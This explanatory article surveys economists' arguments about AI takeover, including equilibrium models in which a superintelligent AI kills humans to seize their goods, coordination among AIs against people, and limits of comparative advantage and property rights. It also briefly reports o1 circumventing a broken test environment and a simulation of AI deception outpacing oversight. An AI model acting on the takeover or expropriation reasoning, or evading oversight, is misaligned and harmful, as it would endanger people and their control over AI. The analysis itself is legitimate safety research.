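# Equilibrium, competition and gains from trade as economists' reasons to doubt AI takeover

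## The 2023 request for a model and the four ideas behind it

AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain control of the world's resources or decisions against human wishes, with or without violence. Writers on AI safety have warned of it for more than twenty years. Economists took up the question later, and those who doubt the warning tend to draw on four familiar ideas from their field: competitors restrain one another, fighting is expensive, trade benefits both sides, and property rights protect people who could not defend their possessions alone. In May 2023 Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, asked the people who fear a catastrophe to state their case as a formal model.

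The case for takeover usually begins with a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers or users did not want. Misalignment can be harmless, as when a chess program with the wrong goal loses games. The concern is a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. Such a system might acquire a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one party to dominate the rest completely. Several AIs that each lack such a lead could still take over together. Takeover also need not end in human extinction, although Cowen and most of those who answered him had extinction in mind.

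### What Cowen asked for

Cowen made the request on EconTalk, a podcast hosted by the economist Russ Roberts, in the episode *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). According to the episode summary, he thinks the worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. Replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects superintelligence to destroy humanity, Cowen said that he had asked many well-informed people for an "actual mathematical model of this process", and that as far as he could establish "there isn't a single model done". The forum post *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* quotes these remarks and his invitation: "Show us your models. Let us see their assumptions and let's talk about those."

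He used research on COVID and climate change as his standard. In both fields, he said, anyone can look at a model and decide whether to like it, and researchers then test it against data. He was therefore asking for the assumptions to be written down, which is possible for almost any argument, and tested against data, which is much harder for an event that has never happened.

One reader of the forum post had built a small simulation in which alignment improves at first, then falls rapidly once the AI's skill at deception exceeds the human capacity for oversight. The reader said Cowen agreed that the simulation was cool but not actual evidence. Another reader pointed to a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which divides the argument for catastrophe into a chain of premises, but doubted that Cowen would like it. A third thought mathematics at this stage would be a "pretense of knowledge",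 because nobody knows whether present technology leads to general AI or what preferences such an AI would have.

Part of the difficulty is that economists use the word "model" in a fairly specific sense. The modeller specifies a set of agents, such as consumers, firms or states, and gives each an aim, usually in the form of a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. The modeller then lists each agent's options and constraints, such as a budget or a technology, and looks for an equilibrium, a situation in which no agent gains by changing its own behaviour, given what the others do. A chain of premises with a probability attached to each has none of this structure.

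If two petrol stations on the same road both charge a high price, either one can take the other's customers by charging slightly less, so the high price is not an equilibrium. Both end up charging a price near cost, where neither gains by changing its price alone. An equilibrium in this sense may be unjust or disastrous for somebody, and it can even leave one party owning everything. The definition also considers only changes made by one party at a time, so the two owners could still do better by agreeing to raise their prices together.

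### Cowen's own grounds for doubt

Cowen's published reasons at the time mostly did not concern trade or market balance, although critics of the economists' position often treat his request as shorthand for a belief in them. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) recommended "radical agnosticism". He argued that nobody at the beginning of printing or of fossil fuels foresaw what those technologies would bring, so every specific scenario for AI is unlikely, including extinction. He added that destruction is easier to describe than a functioning future, so people who reason about AI from a blank slate grow more pessimistic the longer they continue. This position is in some tension with his request, because a model of takeover would be the kind of specific scenario he advises readers to discount. Somebody who cannot foresee a technology's effects also has no particular basis for calling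 it safe.

A second argument concerned financial markets. In a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives (2023) reprinted that November, Cowen wrote that the pessimists lacked an extensive body of peer-reviewed research and that market prices did not reflect the risk of doom. He reasoned that someone who expected the end of the world could probably profit in some intermediate period by betting on volatility and against shares, but few seasoned traders were doing so. The argument depends heavily on that intermediate period, because traders would have to collect their winnings before the catastrophe.

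Cowen was still pressing the point in September 2026, when he challenged the worriers to make forecasts that an investor could use. The commentator Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, answered that the worriers' advice had mostly been to buy. Their thesis begins with a rapid rise in AI capabilities, and that part matters most to an investor, however likely they consider extinction. If Yglesias is right, high share prices are compatible with both views and don't show which is correct.

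Cowen himself reasoned from competition in an early 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He described the pessimists' picture as a big monster that keeps growing among little people, and said that he started instead from "decentralization and competition". He said his view might in some ways be the more pessimistic one, because nobody can simply legislate safety in a decentralised world. In his view, relative safety has historically come from hegemons, meaning dominant states, and he hoped that the United States and some of its allies would lead in AI. He also predicted that AI agents would develop their own markets, currencies and system of property rights, but did not claim that those rights would protect people from AI. He mentioned comparative advantage only when discussing how well different people will delegate work to their AI assistants.

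Cowen also told Patel that he was unsure how much smarter later models could become, though that doubt may have weakened since. In July 2026 hundreds of economists, along with computer scientists and some technology executives, released an open letter saying that AI may become "radically more powerful" over the next ten years, as quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). A podcast from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, names Cowen among the signatories, alongside Paul Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz. The letter deals with wealth and lost jobs, so signing it does not imply a view on takeover. But Cowen's signature suggests that an economist can expect very powerful AI and still find the case for catastrophe unproven.

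### The four ideas

The fuller economic case against takeover thus comes largely from other people, some of whom believe parts of it and some of whom state them to test them. It contains four ideas that are easy to conflate, although each depends on its own assumption.

Many AI systems will check one another. If one tries to seize power, the others stand to lose and have a reason to resist, much as states ally against an aggressor or firms undercut a would-be monopolist. The argument assumes that no single AI pulls far ahead of the rest, that the AIs do not find it more profitable to ally against people, and that their resistance protects humans as well as each other.

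War destroys some of what the parties are fighting over and its result is uncertain, so both sides can usually do better with a settlement that reflects the likely outcome. This argument assumes that an AI would lose a good deal by fighting people. If it could win quickly and with few losses, such a settlement would leave people with very little. A settlement also requires both sides to expect its terms to hold later, which is doubtful when one of them is growing stronger every year.

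Trade can benefit both parties even when they are unequal. An AI might be better than people at every kind of work and still gain by leaving some of it to them, because its own time and equipment have more valuable uses. Economists would say that people have a comparative advantage in that work, meaning that they give up less of other goods by doing it than the AI would. Comparative advantage implies that trade is better than having no dealings at all. Concluding that people are safe requires the further assumption that trade is worth more to the AI than taking their land, energy and materials for its own use.

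Someone has a property right when others respect, willingly or under compulsion, their claim to control and profit from something. These rights protect even people who could never defend a house or a pension by force, because many others rely on the same rules. AIs that own assets and make contracts might likewise hesitate to expropriate humans, that is, to take what they own without payment, for fear of unsettling the rules that protect the AIs' own property. This assumes that AIs cannot keep the rules for themselves while excluding humans.

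### A market model with the option of force

About a year after the broadcast, a writer on LessWrong, an online forum for discussion of AI risk, answered Cowen's request with a model addressed to sceptics with a background in economics. It starts from a standard textbook economy, called Walrasian after the nineteenth-century theorist Léon Walras, with *n* consumers and *m* goods. Each consumer begins with an endowment, a positive quantity of every good, and can exchange it at market prices for a bundle of equal value. Each consumer's utility rises with every additional unit of any good. Nobody produces anything. In equilibrium, all consumers have chosen the best bundle they can afford, and prices equate total demand and total supply for each good.

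The writer then makes consumer 1 a superintelligent AI and gives it one extra choice before trading begins. The variable *k* equals 1 if the AI kills all the other consumers and takes their goods, and 0 if it does not. Its budget becomes:

value of the AI's consumption = (1 − *k*) × value of its own endowment + *k* × value of everybody's endowments

According to the theorem, an equilibrium with *k* = 1 always exists, and no other equilibrium gives the AI higher utility. In the proof, the AI consumes everything in the economy when *k* = 1, and prices adjust so that it wants exactly that amount. With *k* = 0 it cannot get more of any good, so its utility cannot be higher, because its utility never falls when it has more.

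An AI can gain from trade and still gain more by taking everything. Suppose that the AI owns 8 units of steel and 2 of land, that humanity owns 2 of steel and 8 of land, and that each side's utility is the square root of the product of its steel and land. Without trade, the AI's utility is 4. If the two sides trade at a rate of one unit of steel for one of land, each ends up with 5 of both, and the AI's utility rises to 5. If the AI takes everything, it has 10 of both and its utility is 10, twice what it gets from trade.

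The model therefore includes trade, but only the exchange of existing goods. Nobody produces anything, so comparative advantage in production plays no role and the AI loses no future output by killing people. One commenter on the forum asked for an extension that would include the other agents' productive capacity, which might give the AI a reason to keep them alive. The model also has no rival AIs. Only Consumer 1 can use force, which always succeeds, uses no resources and damages none of the goods. In effect, the model assumes a decisive strategic advantage and derives what an AI with ever-growing wants would do with it.

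Its author conceded that adding the option felt almost like cheating, and observed that the agents in most economic models refrain from murder and theft only because the models do not include those choices. This is a fair point, and it limits what the theorem can show about the real world. The theorem does not establish whether any AI will be able to kill everyone, or whether developers will build one with that aim. An AI whose wants could be fully met peacefully would not need violence. The author was optimistic about designing such systems but worried that less restrained AIs would outcompete them.

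The model is mainly useful for getting objectors to say which assumption is wrong. In the steel and land example, the AI would do better to trade if its attack would destroy more than half of all the goods, or if the attack would succeed less than half the time and failure would leave the AI with nothing. Each of the four ideas is a claim that a correction of this kind, for damage, resistance, lost human output or weakened rules, is large enough to matter.

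A large capability gap between AI and humans could shrink all of these corrections. A far more capable attacker would probably win more often and do less damage to what it wants. It could also do more of the work it would otherwise have paid people to do. An economic argument that holds between rough equals may therefore fail when the gap is larger, and its defenders need to say at what point it fails.

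Coordination among AIs, in which several act toward a shared end with or without an agreement, is a separate problem because it could arise even if no AI were far ahead of the others. Suppose the AI's holdings in the example are divided equally between two AIs, and an attack succeeds only if both take part, while an AI that attacks alone loses everything. Under peaceful trade, each AI has a utility of 2.5 and neither gains by attacking alone, so peace is an equilibrium. But if both attack and split the proceeds, each has a utility of 5 and neither would want to withdraw, so the joint attack is also an equilibrium. The LessWrong author expected AIs that each wanted human resources to reach the second outcome, particularly in a world with few leading labs and few advanced models. The author considered incentives that would keep them from cooperating worth researching, but unlikely to arise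 by default.

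## Comparative advantage between people and a far more capable AI

Comparative advantage concerns both production and exchange, but the LessWrong model left out production. David Ricardo set out the theory in 1817 to explain trade between countries. Economists have since applied it to managers and their typists, and more recently to people and AI.

### Hamburgers and cat videos

The forum post *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* describes a person and an AI who can each make hamburgers and cat videos. The person needs 10,000 joules to make either one, while the AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. The AI has an absolute advantage in both goods, meaning that it needs fewer resources to make each of them.

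| | Energy per hamburger | Energy per video | Hamburgers forgone per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10,000 J | 10,000 J | 1 |
| AI | 5 J | 20 J | 4 |

The last column determines who should make what. A person who makes a video gives up one hamburger, while the AI gives up four, because it could have made them with the 20 joules it spends on a video. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in videos, despite using 500 times as much energy on each one, and the AI has a comparative advantage in hamburgers.

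Suppose one video trades for two hamburgers. The person makes a video using 10,000 joules and exchanges it for two hamburgers that would have taken 20,000 joules to make at home. The AI makes those two hamburgers using 10 joules and receives a video that would have taken it 20. The trade saves the person 10,000 joules and the AI 10. Any exchange rate between one and four hamburgers per video would benefit both.

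The size of the capability gap does not affect this range. If the AI became ten times as efficient at both goods, it would still give up four hamburgers to make a video, and both sides would still gain from trading at the same prices. This is why economists sometimes cite the theorem in response to the claim that AI will outperform people at everything.

### What the theorem takes as given

The theorem compares trade with what each side could make alone from its own resources. This comparison is only relevant if each side keeps those resources when it declines to trade. The theorem also assumes that neither side can seize what the other has or take the other's place. And it leaves out the time and effort of dealing with the other side, such as giving instructions and checking the work.

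If the AI can seize the person's energy, it gains far more than it would by trading, as in the steel and land example. A person uses 10,000 joules to make one video, and the AI could make 500 videos with the same energy. Trading for the video saves the AI 10 joules, a thousandth of what it would get by taking the energy.

The forum post then supposes that the person can make a hundred videos a day and that the world lasts only that day. Seizing the energy would give the AI 50,000 videos, so the author reckons it would try even with one chance in 50,000 of succeeding. This assumes that a failed attempt would lose the AI only about one video. If failure also ended the day's trade, the AI would be risking a hundred savings of 10 joules each, and would need about one chance in a thousand for the attempt to be worthwhile.

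More generally, let *p* be the AI's chance of success, *R* the energy it gets by winning, *G* its gain from peaceful trade and *L* its loss from a failed attempt, apart from the lost trade. An attempt pays on average if:

*p* > (*G* + *L*) / (*R* + *L*)

In the example, *R* is 1,000,000 joules and *G* is 1,000. If *L* is zero, the AI needs a 0.1 per cent chance of success. If it would also lose 1,000,000 joules of its own by failing, it needs a 50.05 per cent chance, compared with 50 per cent without any trade. Nearly all of the protection therefore comes from people's ability to make an attack fail and to make the AI lose a lot when it does. The post similarly concludes that comparative advantage will lead an AI to trade with people who are already secure, but provides no extra security to those who are not.

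Countries rarely face such a strong temptation. According to the post, hardly any country is better than another at everything, and much of a country's value lies in its people, whom an invader would have to win over, and its infrastructure, which an invader would have to rebuild. Public opinion and diplomatic custom also restrain governments. The record of peaceful trade between unequal countries is therefore weaker evidence about AI than it might seem.

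An AI could replace people without using force. It can run more copies of itself wherever it has computers and power, so the choice may be between giving resources to a human worker and giving them to another copy. Suppose the AI respects property but can buy energy on an open market. It could offer almost 500 videos for the 10,000 joules a person needs to make one, and people who had to buy their energy could not afford to keep working. People who owned energy would do better to sell it than to work with it. The AI could make 2,000 hamburgers with 10,000 joules, so even if it paid the owner only one per cent of that value, the owner would receive 20 hamburgers, compared with two for making a video. These owners would live on their assets instead of wages, and would depend more on property rights than on any skill.

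The effort of dealing with a person can rule out trade altogether. The person will not accept less than one hamburger for a video, and making that hamburger takes the AI 5 joules, so the AI can save at most 15 joules per video. If explaining the task, waiting for the result and correcting mistakes use more than that, no exchange rate leaves both sides better off. A parent in a hurry may turn down a toddler's offer to cook dinner for the same reason.

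There is a range of workable prices however wide the capability gap, but as the gap widens, the AI gains less from trade and could gain more from the person's resources. If the AI became ten times as efficient, the most it could save on a video would fall to 1.5 joules, while the person would be just as slow and make as many mistakes. The person's 10,000 joules would be enough for the AI to make 5,000 videos instead of 500.

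### Noah Smith on scarce computing

In March 2024, the economics blogger Noah Smith published a widely discussed version of the optimistic case, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Smith (2024) accepts that AI may surpass people at every task but argues that most people could still have well-paid work. He gives the example of a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because the venture capitalist's time is limited and is better spent on deals. Smith argues that AI is similarly limited by compute, the supply of computing power, which every AI uses and human brains and muscles do not.

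In Smith's example, a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. The AI is five times better at medicine, but using it there would give up $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000. Together they produce $2,200 when the AI does engineering and the human sees patients. Moving the AI to medicine would reduce the total to $1,000 plus whatever the human can earn at something else, which Smith takes to be much less than $200.

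Many technologists told Smith that compute would become too cheap for comparative advantage to matter. He replied that no amount of compute would make it irrelevant, because a society with more AI is richer, and its extra spending raises the value of compute in its best uses. Assigning compute to a less valuable use therefore always means giving up a more valuable one.

That is correct but incomplete, because the human doctor's pay depends on what the compute costs. Suppose the same compute cost $500 instead of $2,000. A patient could then buy $1,000 worth of AI medicine for $500, and the human doctor would have to charge $100 or less to offer the same value for money.

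The cost of a given level of AI ability has fallen very quickly. A May 2026 article on the economics website Econlib cites an estimate that running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, became 280 times cheaper between 2022 and 2024. But the article argues that physical limits will keep compute scarce. Transistor gates on current chips are spaced about 48 nanometres apart, and the smallest possible gate is one carbon atom wide, about 0.34 nanometres. The article concludes that density can still improve roughly 140-fold. However, 140 is a ratio of lengths. The number of components that fit on a surface grows with the square of that ratio, nearly 20,000, and manufacturers can also make more chips.

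Smith allowed for one large exception. People and AI both need energy, whereas compute limits only AI. If AI became valuable enough, its owners could bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford fuel, manufactured goods or even food. Smith mentioned milder precedents, such as agribusiness using most of the Colorado River's water while nearby households sometimes run short. He expected most governments to intervene before people starved, by taxing the owners of AI or limiting its use of resources. He also thought that the difficulty of making chips might limit AI more than energy would.

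When Smith republished *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* on his newsletter, Noahpinion, in 2026, he emphasised the exception more. He pointed out that he had called good jobs possible, not guaranteed, and that readers could take the essay as an argument for laws to stop data centres using too much energy and land. In the original, he also assumed that people own the AIs and receive the profits. He listed AIs eventually owning their own means of production as a separate worry. His argument is therefore about employment while people are still in charge, and he does not use it to show that they will stay in charge.

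### Yudkowsky on $77 of sunlight

Later in 2024, Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* argued against relying on trade. His organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), republished it from Twitter. He does not mention Smith and was answering "e/accs", enthusiasts for faster AI development, who had claimed that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large.

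Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth would mean giving up that share of the energy. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is about $77. Arnault will not give someone $77 just because he can spare it, and a superintelligence might likewise not leave Earth its sunlight.

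Comparative advantage does not imply that people could buy the sunlight they need. They would have to use it to make something that a superintelligence valued more than whatever the superintelligence could make from the same light. Yudkowsky compares the plan of buying sunlight to selling Arnault an Oreo cookie for $77. Arnault might want a cookie, and might even value one at more than $77, but he can get it more cheaply elsewhere. Yudkowsky adds that the theorem's arithmetic assumes that everyone's labour will go on existing, no matter how many resources are needed to support it.

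Although Yudkowsky and Smith reach different conclusions, both think comparative advantage may fail to protect people who need the same scarce input as AI. But Smith counts on governments to reserve enough of that input for humans, while Yudkowsky has in mind superintelligences that no government could restrain.

The $77 figure also gives optimists an argument. If sparing Earth means giving up so little, a superintelligence with even a faint preference for human survival might do it. Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence that wanted to keep people alive could do so with relatively little energy. He puts the power needed to run every human body at 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. But he objects that nobody knows how to give an AI that preference. Even without it, a superintelligence might leave Earth alone if capturing the light took slightly more effort than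 the light was worth. The $77 figure, however, assumes that the AI already commands the Sun's output. If the AI had not yet left Earth, people would hold a much larger share of everything it could use.

Yudkowsky must also assume that at least one superintelligence would want all the sunlight it could get. He argues that companies will keep building systems that persist until they solve a problem, because those systems earn more. In a security test of OpenAI's o1 model, for instance, the program it was supposed to break into had failed to start, and o1 found a way to start it and read out the answer. This is reasonable evidence that training for hard problems produces persistence, but weaker evidence for the separate claim that an AI's wants would have no limit.

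### Wages after full automation

A wage can be positive and still too low to live on. Suppose a machine can do somebody's job for $1 an hour. Employers will not pay a person much more than that, so eight hours of work will earn about $8. If food and shelter cost $20 a day, the person will not earn enough to cover them, despite having a job and a comparative advantage.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what people would earn after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute. He assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit. Some work, such as producing energy or food, is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy cannot keep growing unless the amount of that work also grows or its price rises without limit. Other work, such as hospitality or the arts, is supplementary.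 In his model, AI eventually takes on every kind of bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it alongside AI.

At that point, a person who does a piece of work frees the compute that would otherwise have done it. If the work needs *α* units of compute, and each unit can produce *A* units of output elsewhere, the person has added *A* × *α* to total output. In a competitive market the person earns the same amount. People do best by choosing, from the work they are able to do, whatever saves the most compute. Restrepo calls this saving the compute-equivalent units (CEU) of their skill:

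wage = *A* × CEU

Supplementary work that AI leaves to people pays less than this. If it paid more, it would be worth automating.

The same rule gives a price in the hamburger example. Restrepo notes that a trading partner with enough resources produces both goods and so fixes their relative price. If the AI makes videos as well as hamburgers, a video sells for four hamburgers, because each video takes the AI 20 joules to make, the same as four hamburgers. This is the highest price at which the AI would still trade, and it gives the person the whole gain from trade. Even so, the person uses 10,000 joules to earn what the AI can make with 20. The AI would lose nothing if the person disappeared, because it could make the video itself with the same 20 joules. Mohseni's bargaining model formalizes how much humans must contribute for an AI to need them.

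Several AIs competing to buy human-made videos would push the price towards four hamburgers. If the AIs coordinated as buyers, they could push it down towards one, at which a person would do no better by trading than by being self-sufficient. Coordination could therefore deprive people of their gains from trade even if no AI used force.

In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls to zero as compute grows. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, or at most about 10²⁸ for eight billion people. The economy's computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴.

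Workers can receive a shrinking share of a growing total without being paid less, and Restrepo proves that wages as a whole would be at least as high as before AGI. He imagines a small, representative group of workers who withdraw to a zone without AI and produce things the old way. If they could produce more there than they earn outside, the economy would gain from their leaving. No such gains remain in a competitive equilibrium, so they must earn at least as much outside the zone as they could produce inside it.

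This repeats Ricardo's comparison with self-sufficiency and has the same weakness. As Restrepo says, the argument fails if production needs other finite inputs, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy, and notes that the sum of wages and returns to land would still rise, but that rise would help only people who owned some of the land.

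Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reach a bleaker result for wages. They treat production as a combination of many small tasks that complement one another, so a shortage in one holds back the rest. At any moment, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* the amount of capital and *L* the number of workers, with capital measured so that one unit does as much of an automated task as one worker. Workers earn more than machines as long as:

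*K* / *L* > Φ / (1 − Φ)

When this holds, each automated task has more capital than each remaining task has workers, so labour is scarcer than capital. As automation spreads, workers crowd into fewer tasks and capital is spread over more. Eventually labour is no longer scarcer, people work alongside machines on the same tasks, and a worker earns only as much as a unit of capital.

Wages can fall abruptly. In one example with ten units of capital per worker and strongly complementary tasks, wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of the work. They then drop by about 85 per cent, and labour has lost its premium by the time machines can do 91 per cent. In a simulation that reaches full automation in 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the end. If full automation takes five years, they collapse after about three. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, the wage starts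 at about 1.4 units of output and ends at 0.5, a loss of nearly two-thirds, while the economy goes on to grow by 18 per cent a year.

Wages can also recover. In a simulation with a sudden burst of automation but a long tail of tasks that machines cannot do, wages begin rising again around year nine, once enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce. Adding an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, prevents this recovery. It limits how much capital is worth accumulating, so automation always overtakes capital accumulation if the automated share of tasks keeps approaching 100 per cent. When Korinek and Suh assigned a tenth of output to the fixed input, in a scenario where some tasks would always remain unautomated, wages peaked after about 10 years and lost their scarcity premium after 25.

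Restrepo proves that total wages cannot fall, yet they collapse in this model because the two analyses start from different economies. Restrepo's initial economy consists of workers with no compute or other capital. Korinek and Suh start with machines doing 61 per cent of tasks, which makes the remaining human work valuable. In their model without a fixed input, wages under full automation return to 0.5, the same wage that a completely unautomated economy would pay. Both papers are therefore consistent with a wage floor equal to what people could produce without machines. That floor may be far below what workers in rich countries earn today, and it assumes that people still have the land and energy to produce anything.

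### The horse population

Draft horses are the usual example of workers whose earnings fell below the cost of keeping them alive. Long before he challenged the AI pessimists, Cowen asked where exactly the model fails for horses in *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?*, a short post on the blog Marginal Revolution in December 2012. The following year, in a list of the theory's limitations that Smith quotes, Cowen noted that people do send horses to the glue factory, "so to speak".

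According to Matthew Lowenstein, a historian at the Hoover Institution, better human technology increased demand for horses for most of the roughly 6,000 years in which people have kept them. Railways took over long-distance haulage, but they increased traffic so much that the need for horses on short journeys more than made up for the loss. Railway companies also used horses to move wagons. Predictions that canals, railways and even bicycles would make horses obsolete proved wrong for generations.

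The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the Industrial Revolution, and had fallen below two million by 1924. Lowenstein's figures for the United States show more than 25 million horses, ponies and donkeys in 1920 and about 3 million by 1970. Another count puts the American peak at about 20 million in 1912 and the low at 4.5 million in 1959, with a partial recovery since, presumably because people enjoy riding. Replacing horses on farms took decades even after engines could do nearly everything a horse could, because it also required paved roads, combine harvesters and lorries.

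There was always some price at which a horse was worth hiring, but that price stopped covering the horse's upkeep. Smith observes that feed became cheaper over the period. But city land for stables and people's time to look after the animals became scarce, and both had more profitable uses once motor vehicles arrived. Horses were also never parties to a trade. They owned nothing and could not leave, and their owners decided whether to keep them. The theorem therefore never implied that horses would gain, because it compares trade with self-sufficiency, which horses did not have.

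Lowenstein thinks an AI with its own goals would face a similar incentive even if it had nothing against people, because supporting them would use resources it could put to other purposes. People were fond of horses, but not enough to keep devoting vast areas of land to horse feed. Lowenstein concludes that neither trade nor competition among superintelligences is likely to protect humans, and recommends dramatically slowing or halting the development of advanced AI.

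### How people differ from horses

Maxwell Tabarrok had earlier argued that AGI would not make human labour worthless, and many readers responded by asking about horses. In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) gives three reasons to expect a better outcome for people than for horses.

Tabarrok first argues that AIs and people may not be perfect substitutes. Two kinds of worker are perfect substitutes if one can replace the other at the same rate in every task. An engine was roughly 100 times better than a horse at everything, so horses had nothing to specialise in. An AI might be worth 1,000 human software engineers but only two human economists, and that difference would leave people room to specialise. Tabarrok also cites evidence that even workers with and without degrees are far from perfect substitutes for each other. When substitution is imperfect, adding AIs increases how much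 each person can produce. He acknowledges that the price of what people make could fall faster than their output rises, which would still lower their wages.

The AI's advantage is already uneven in the hamburger example, at 2,000 times for hamburgers and 500 times for videos, and the person still cannot earn more than 20 joules for a video. Restrepo also lets the compute needed to replace a person vary by task, and finds a ceiling on every wage. In Korinek and Suh's model, the point at which labour stops being scarce does not depend on how strongly the tasks complement one another. Imperfect substitution therefore preserves a reason to trade, but does little to support wages once AI can do each task cheaply. The comparison with graduates is also limited, because graduates can't be mass-produced the way AI can.

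Tabarrok's next reason is that people, unlike horses, can use new technology and capital. Farmers still earn a living although food has become much cheaper, because each of them can produce far more with a tractor. If AI can drive the tractor too, a human driver is worth only what the farm saves by not running an AI driver. But progress could also raise that saving. In Korinek and Suh's model, returns to labour rise along with returns to capital when AI automates research. In Restrepo's extension to scientific work, technology multiplies the output of both compute and people, so pay can keep growing even as labour's share of income disappears. This is probably the strongest support for Tabarrok on wages, although a shortage of land or energy could still undo the wage gains.

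Tabarrok also points out that people own the AIs, so they will receive the extra income and can spend it on things that other people make, including handmade luxuries, restaurant service and healthcare. Horses, by contrast, had no money to spend on the services of other horses. Korinek and Suh find that if societies reserve enough jobs for humans, such as priest and judge, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. Tabarrok concedes that his argument could fail if AIs produced some expensive good that absorbed most of people's income, such as status goods in a virtual world. It could also fail if robots with human-like intelligence replaced many workers without adding much to growth.

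The clearest difference between people and horses is that people can own property, which would protect those who could no longer earn a living wage. But Tabarrok assumes that people keep control of AI and the wealth it produces, and an AI takeover would end that control.

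## Property rights as protection: Hanson's retirement argument and Assadi's proposal

Many retired people live on what they own, without working. In 2009 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University like Cowen, suggested that humans could live much the same way among machines far more capable than they are.

### Hanson on choosing a country

Hanson asked his law and economics students what kind of robots they wanted in the future. Most wanted weak, short-lived robots with lower status than people. At a workshop around the same time, about two dozen experts were mostly willing to accept extremely capable robots but thought it very important to give them the right values. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson argued that both groups had missed what matters most.

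Hanson asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. Most would want friends there, cheap goods, employers who valued their skills, and little risk of theft or violence. Hardly anyone would look for a country of short, stupid and sickly people, or choose by reading a survey of the inhabitants' values. Someone choosing a place to retire would care less about employers but just as much about friends, prices and safety.

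While robots are not vastly more capable than people, Hanson wants them to be skilled and law-abiding, because such robots make the best partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, people are in the retiree's position. People then have little to sell and mainly need robots to respect their property. Hanson thinks this arrangement could last a long time if robots keep the peace with people under the same law that they use among themselves. In such a rich universe, he writes, humanity's retirement income should buy "a comfortable if not central place".

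Hanson ranks shared law above shared values because trade under a common law requires little agreement. A baker and a customer can trade even if they disagree about religion, politics and the purpose of life. If robots get what they want mainly through exchanges that both sides accept, people need not care much what robots want. Hanson allows some exceptions, such as newcomers who crowd one's favourite hiking trails. Two other exceptions matter more for takeover, since newcomers to a democracy might vote to overturn the law, and very unhappy ones might revolt.

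Hanson's argument depends heavily on humans and robots sharing the same law, since robots could repeal a separate law for humans without affecting anyone else. He says little about why vastly more capable robots would keep to a shared law. One reader asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips, and argued that the law would need effective ways to prevent any one party from centralising power. Another asked why designers who could make robots value obeying the law would not also give them other good values.

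### Wages and property for AIs

In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), Guive Assadi argues that fear for their own property would give AIs a reason to obey shared laws. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. He proposes that AIs should be free to refuse work, earn wages, make contracts and own anything a person can own. In a long podcast interview with Daniel Filan, AXRP's *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he said that the models of the time did not need these rights and that they should go to AIs whose goals persist from one setting to another. Under his proposal, people would no longer own AIs, but they could own land, chip suppliers and other companies, and live on the returns.

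Assadi's proposal does not require AIs to need people, and he thinks his argument holds even when human labour is worthless. By contrast, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety*, which also recommends AI rights as a way to make peace advantageous, assumes that AIs will want to buy human labour, and *Against Coercion* (2026) relies on AIs needing human society to maintain power grids, supply chains and legal institutions.

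Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi accepts that affection for Alaskans is part of the reason they have not done this, but he thinks the main reason is that every other American would wonder who was next. People who expect to lose what they build have less reason to work or invest, so everyone would have less to buy, even those who kept their own property.

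Assadi's evidence is War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks nationalised Russian industry without compensation, requisitioned peasants' crops and eliminated private trade between 1918 and 1921. Lenin had predicted that Russia would be the greatest state in the world within six months. According to the figures Assadi gave Filan, industrial output instead fell by 80 per cent, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, while Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 per cent of their people. Russia had also just fought in the First World War and was in the middle of a civil war, so the figures do not isolate the effect of expropriation. Because the Bolsheviks took from nearly every kind of owner at once, their failure is good evidence that a complex economy needs some owners to have secure property, but much weaker evidence that all of them must.

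Assadi describes secure property as a focal point, an arrangement that people keep to because each expects the others to keep to it. Another example is driving on the right, where even a motorist who would rather everyone drove on the left keeps right. AIs that took everything from humans would have less reason to expect other AIs to leave their own property alone. Assadi thinks that, as long as no AI could seize everything by itself, this would restrain even an AI that wanted only paperclips, which could work and invest to buy them.

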